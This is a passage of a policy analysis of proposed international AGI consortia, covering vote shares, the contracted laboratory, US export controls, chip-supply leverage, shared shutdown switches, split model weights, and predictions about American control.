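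The American share of the vote depends on who else holds voting equity, because equity held by companies carries no votes. If all 100 points did carry votes, the nine founders together would have 67 percent, barely above two thirds. Assuming the eight smaller founders had equal stakes, Washington would then need all of them to pass a major decision, unless other states with equity also supported it.

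| States with votes | Points that carry votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and states that bought all 23 points | 100 | 52.0% |
| Founders, and states that bought all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% |
| Founders and countries in good standing (companies bought the 23) | 77 | 67.5% |
| Founders only (companies bought the 23) | 67 | 77.6% |

In the last two rows, Washington has more than two thirds of the votes by itself.

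The draft treaty in the appendix to MacAskill's note does not fully settle which row applies. It sets the threshold as a share of votes and gives companies none, which suggests that their equity is not counted in the total. It also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and countries in good standing are not members, so their 10 points probably carry no votes either. The project would then start in the last row, because nobody would yet have bought any of the 23 points. States would have to buy more than 11 of those points to bring the American share below two thirds.

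A larger problem is that the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision and omits the second condition, the count of founders. Washington could therefore make every major decision alone while it held two thirds of the votes. Amending the treaty is one of these decisions, so Washington could also cancel the later renegotiation that the treaty promises. The omission is probably unintentional, since MacAskill's stated purpose is to constrain American power over the most important decisions.

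Restoring the condition would greatly reduce Washington's power to initiate decisions. Suppose Washington already has two thirds of the votes. A major decision then passes when Washington and at least five of the other eight founders support it, which happens in 93 of the 512 ways the nine can vote. On Coleman's measures, Washington's power to prevent a decision is still 1, but its power to initiate one drops from 1 to 93/419, or 0.22. Each other founder's power to prevent a decision rises from zero to 35/93, or 0.38. Comsat's power to initiate a listed decision at Intelsat was about 0.7 in 1964, so the condition would restrict Washington more than the interim rules restricted Comsat.

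These figures assume that the founders are independent, but most of them rely on the United States for their defence. Four founders would have to refuse together to block a major decision. Close American allies do sometimes refuse, even when the United States has made its wishes clear, as the IAEA's board showed in 2005.

The list of major decisions also omits the budget and the choice of the project's head. A general safety policy needs two thirds of the votes, but the draft does not specify who decides whether a particular training run complies with it. If the board decides this by simple majority, Washington will control the outcome.

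### The contracted laboratory

MacAskill suggests Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as the contractor, and all three are American or belong to an American company. The partners would be better protected than Intelsat's partners were, because they would vote on which laboratory to hire, whereas the 1964 treaty named Comsat as manager, and because the project would own the models.

Once the contract was signed, though, the laboratory would have much of the influence that Comsat had. Its staff would plan the training runs, choose most of the tests and know what a model could do before any government did. Partners could refuse to deploy a model, but they could not order the laboratory to train a different one, because instructions would need only a simple majority, which Washington would hold.

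Comsat's record suggests that the first signs of trouble would be small. An AI company that also sold its own products could, like Comsat, charge the partners for work that mainly helped its own business. The partners would notice only if they had their own technical staff inside the laboratory, with access to the training records.

### American law and American sites

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off foreign staff without a vote. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic turned the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.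 A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

Four days after the shutdown, the Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed a motion on it, *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*. They wrote that access to a strategic technology must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries, and asked the government to work with European partners on computing power, research and talent. In August, Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access solely because of an American decision that they had no say in and could not appeal.

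A similar order issued to a consortium's laboratory would bar the partners' scientists and inspectors, since they would be foreign nationals too. A treaty could exempt them, but Congress could end the exemption, because American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty.

Much of the equipment would be under the same law. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States and put the American national security services in charge of protecting them. MacAskill would put half of the computing power there and the other half in the territory of other founders. If the eight shared their half equally, each would have about 6 percent of the total, far less than the half in the United States.

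The partners' half might also do less work if it is spread across several sites. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the computers were in separate places. At that rate, the partners' 50 percent would do the work of 22 to 29 percent on one site, though engineers may have reduced the slowdown since then.

CERN's hosts are a poor guide to the host of an AGI consortium, because CERN's other members pay most of the budget and could build accelerators without the hosts. A host that also had most of the money, the leading laboratory and the strongest army would need its partners' goodwill less.

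### Chips: the partners' best card

The United States needed little technology from its allies to build Intelsat. Forethought points out that AGI is different, because nobody can currently replace TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, or ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. Companies in Japan and South Korea are also important suppliers. The allies therefore own a bottleneck input of the kind described in the earlier cases.

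MacAskill's list of threats that they could make is correspondingly long. They could withhold chips or machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. Belfield adds that they could start a joint project of their own. But there are several reasons to expect less from this than the list suggests:

- Taiwan is not one of MacAskill's founders. He leaves it out so that China is more likely to join, which means the government with the strongest card has no founder's vote.
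- A supplier has leverage until it delivers. Forethought notes that American dependence could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI, or once it can make them at home.
- East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves alone or that Britain or France could take over the role.
- American companies design most of the chips that the allies manufacture, so both sides can cut off supply.

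The plan also asks the suppliers to give up their leverage at the start by promising a certain number of chips, perhaps sold only to the project, in return for membership. The history of Symphonie suggests doing the opposite, since the United States kept its leverage over European satellites by agreeing to launches one at a time and setting conditions for each. The Netherlands and its neighbours would keep more influence if they renewed their supply promises every year and could stop supplying the project if it broke its rules.

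The bridge powers' project would have the reverse problem. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. In one dataset from October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 79,000 for the other six G7 members combined. The blueprint assumes that the project can keep buying chips from American companies. An American official could therefore attach conditions to those sales, as NASA did to Symphonie's launches.

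Such conditions can also change with an election. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models in January 2025. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept the controls on chips. Seventeen months after the Biden rule, it issued its own order against Anthropic's models.

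### Posts and emergencies

MacAskill's plan has no rule on who would run the project. If the choice is an ordinary decision, the United States can make it. Experience at the World Bank and the UN suggests that the United States would care most about a few posts, in this case probably the heads of security and of technical work. It might happily accept a Canadian or Japanese director above them, which would make the project look more balanced than it was.

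The plan has no procedure for emergencies either. A sudden advance in AI could easily be the kind of urgent case in which Stone expects the strongest member to override the rules. The partners might do better to allow exceptions that expire.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for halting dangerous AI work instead of sharing it, contains an expiry rule of this kind. Its technical body can make certain changes quickly, but they lapse after a set period unless an executive council approves them, and every council member has a veto. Under MacAskill's simple majority, by contrast, the United States could introduce an emergency measure and keep it in force alone. An expiry rule would not stop a government that was ready to ignore the body altogether, but that government would have to break the rules openly.

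### Shared switches and divided models

Two of MacAskill's safeguards would not depend on votes. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to "kill switches" for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and give every founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Both safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists, but neither is in the draft treaty.

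If a partner held one of the keys, the other side would need its cooperation before acting. With only written rules, a partner can do no more than complain after it discovers a broken promise.

Designers still have to choose how many members must act together to shut the system down. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2 percent chance a year of pressing its switch by mistake or to extract a concession. If any single switch works, the chance of an unwanted shutdown is about 17 percent a year. If three members must press together, and their decisions to press are independent, it is below 0.1 percent. But the United States could then keep the system running against its partners' will by winning over six of the other eight members or disabling their switches, rather than all eight. Bostrom mentions a similar arrangement, in which a set number of key-holders could disable the hardware remotely.

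The key arrangement also conflicts with the voting rules, because six of the eight smaller founders could decrypt a model without the United States but could never vote to release one without it. The United States would probably insist that no combination of key parts work without its own. The partners could reasonably ask that decryption also always require at least some of them.

A host with physical control of the site could get around much of this. Computers must hold a model in usable form to run it, and people with access to the machines might copy it then. Engineers could disconnect a remote switch. Secure hardware would make both harder, but the host's own guards and technicians would be best placed to defeat it. Even if the partners locked the model, the host would still have the chips, and the laboratory's staff would still know how it was trained. Belfield writes that the most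 capable systems take months to train, so the partners might gain only that much time.

The partners could use their leverage if they were able to continue the work elsewhere. Bostrom suggests that a foreign government could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on its own territory if the United States broke its commitments. Shared shutdown switches and divided models are therefore most useful when the partners also have their own sites, trained staff and a way to combine their parts of the model. The developers who signed the Paris Declaration promised a much weaker form of shared control, since they would keep control of the means of shutting down a model.

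### The case that partners would dilute American control

If no consortium forms, the partners' most likely alternative is an American project in which they have no rights. Britain and Canada were in a similar position with the Manhattan Project. Belfield recalls that they gave it research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Joint ownership of the models and half the data centres would be a large gain over having no rights, even if the United States held 52 percent of the votes.

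The partners would also have a say in what the AI may do. MacAskill's draft makes the limits on the AI's constitution, the document that sets its values and rules, a major decision. One example it gives is that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. None of the earlier consortia could build such a restraint into its product. An Intelsat satellite, for instance, relayed whatever its operators sent. An AI that reliably refused to help one member seize control would protect the others even if they lost every vote. This protection would require dependable training methods, which nobody has yet developed, and a way for the partners to check the result.

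Joint projects are also harder to run in secret. Belfield argues that several governments and companies would need to know when a large training run was due and how much computing power it would use. An American leader planning a surprise move against a rival would have to persuade these partners or hide the plan from them. Consulting allies sometimes restrained Washington in Korea.

Their consent has value to Washington as well. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers treaties that restrict AI until a global project exists. If such a treaty could end only after a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. That right would give a small country more influence than any share of the votes could.

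### The case that partners would conceal it

MacAskill reassures American readers that under his plan "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens". Belfield says one advantage for Washington is that a rival would find it harder to call a joint project illegitimate. Washington could gain this advantage without letting its partners decide anything, and in Belfield's version they would decide nothing. The UN Command in Korea worked the same way.

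A consortium could even leave the partners worse off than an openly American project. Under MacAskill's draft, members could not train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved. The rule would bind the United States too, but its companies would be doing the project's training, so they would keep their skills while other countries' laboratories lost theirs. After a few years, a partner that left would find it much harder to resume training large models on its own.

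*AGI and World Government*, Forethought's companion note, raises a problem for its own recommendation. If one country led alone, others could threaten it with war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment until it shared the technology. A consortium would be militarily stronger, might include the entire chip supply chain and would leave fewer outsiders able to resist. Unless its members could restrain one another, nothing would replace the outside checks it removed.

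The two arguments mostly concern different decisions, so they are more compatible than they seem. If the treaty includes the founder count, the partners could probably stop a deployment they all feared, but they would have little effect on how the project ran from day to day. Without it, the concealment argument is much stronger. Either way, the partners' position after a serious breach depends on what they can still operate themselves.

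### How AGI differs from the earlier technologies

**The stakes are higher than they were for Intelsat.** Forethought put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion in 2025 and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could by definition do almost any paid work. Partners might accept a small share of such a large market, which would make it easier to reach an agreement on American terms. The military uses are also more important. Export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from American military satellites, and an AGI project would involve far more such information.

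**Events could move faster than the rules.** Intelsat's partners needed seven years to win a new agreement and fifteen to replace the manager. MacAskill's draft schedules its own renegotiation for no later than five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes first. But Forethought thinks self-improving AI could give the first project an overwhelming advantage soon after AGI. If so, the partners would start renegotiating after they had lost their bargaining power. They would have more of it if renegotiation were set for a date before AGI, such as the start of each larger training run.

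**Secrecy would keep partners out.** Visiting scientists do most of the experiments at CERN. By contrast, Belfield writes that protection against foreign spies might require measures such as windowless rooms, intrusive background checks and, at many government sites, citizenship of the host country. The people who understood the project best would then mostly be American. Weaker security would let more partners in but also make theft by an outside power more likely.

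**The American lead may grow.** It shrank in most of the earlier cases, including satellites and rockets, but better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. If the leader starts with twice its partners' ability, and its ability doubles every six months while theirs doubles every year, the ratio after two years is eight to one. Forethought accepts that a growing lead would make the United States less willing than it was in 1964 to trade away later influence.

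The lead might not grow, because others can copy the leader's advances. Abecassis and colleagues note that some freely available models had come within about three months of the best closed ones in certain abilities, though they expect governments to restrict such releases as models become more dangerous. Faster progress would strengthen the consortium as a whole if every founder had the weights and people who understood them, but it would strengthen the United States if only the contracted laboratory had them.

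### Predictions that could prove wrong

The cases support the following predictions, with more confidence in the first three than in the rest.

1. **The United States will not join an AGI consortium that can overrule it on deployment.** It will have a majority of the votes or a veto. A signed treaty that let the other members deploy a model over its objection would refute this.
2. **The partners will win more before they sign than in votes afterwards.** Their main concessions will come from the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean or Taiwanese hold over chips. The prediction fails if the partners later win a well-documented conflict on a major matter after the United States has all the chips it needs.
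3. **The first serious dispute will be about access.** It will concern which nationalities may use a model or enter the laboratory, and American law will decide it. A binding exemption for partner staff that survived a crisis would show otherwise.
4. **Washington will make at least one important decision first and consult afterwards.** It will cite security, and most partners will stay. If several of them left, or forced it to reverse the decision, they would have more power than these cases suggest.
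5. **A project without the superpowers will have no dominant member, but its members will quarrel over sites and contracts.** It will also still depend on American chips in its first years. This would be wrong if the members quickly agreed on one lead laboratory, or if they found another supplier.
6. **A renegotiation that waits until after AGI will not reduce American control unless the partners can already run the models themselves.** If they won a large concession without that ability, then either the American lead did not grow or Washington valued their consent more than expected.
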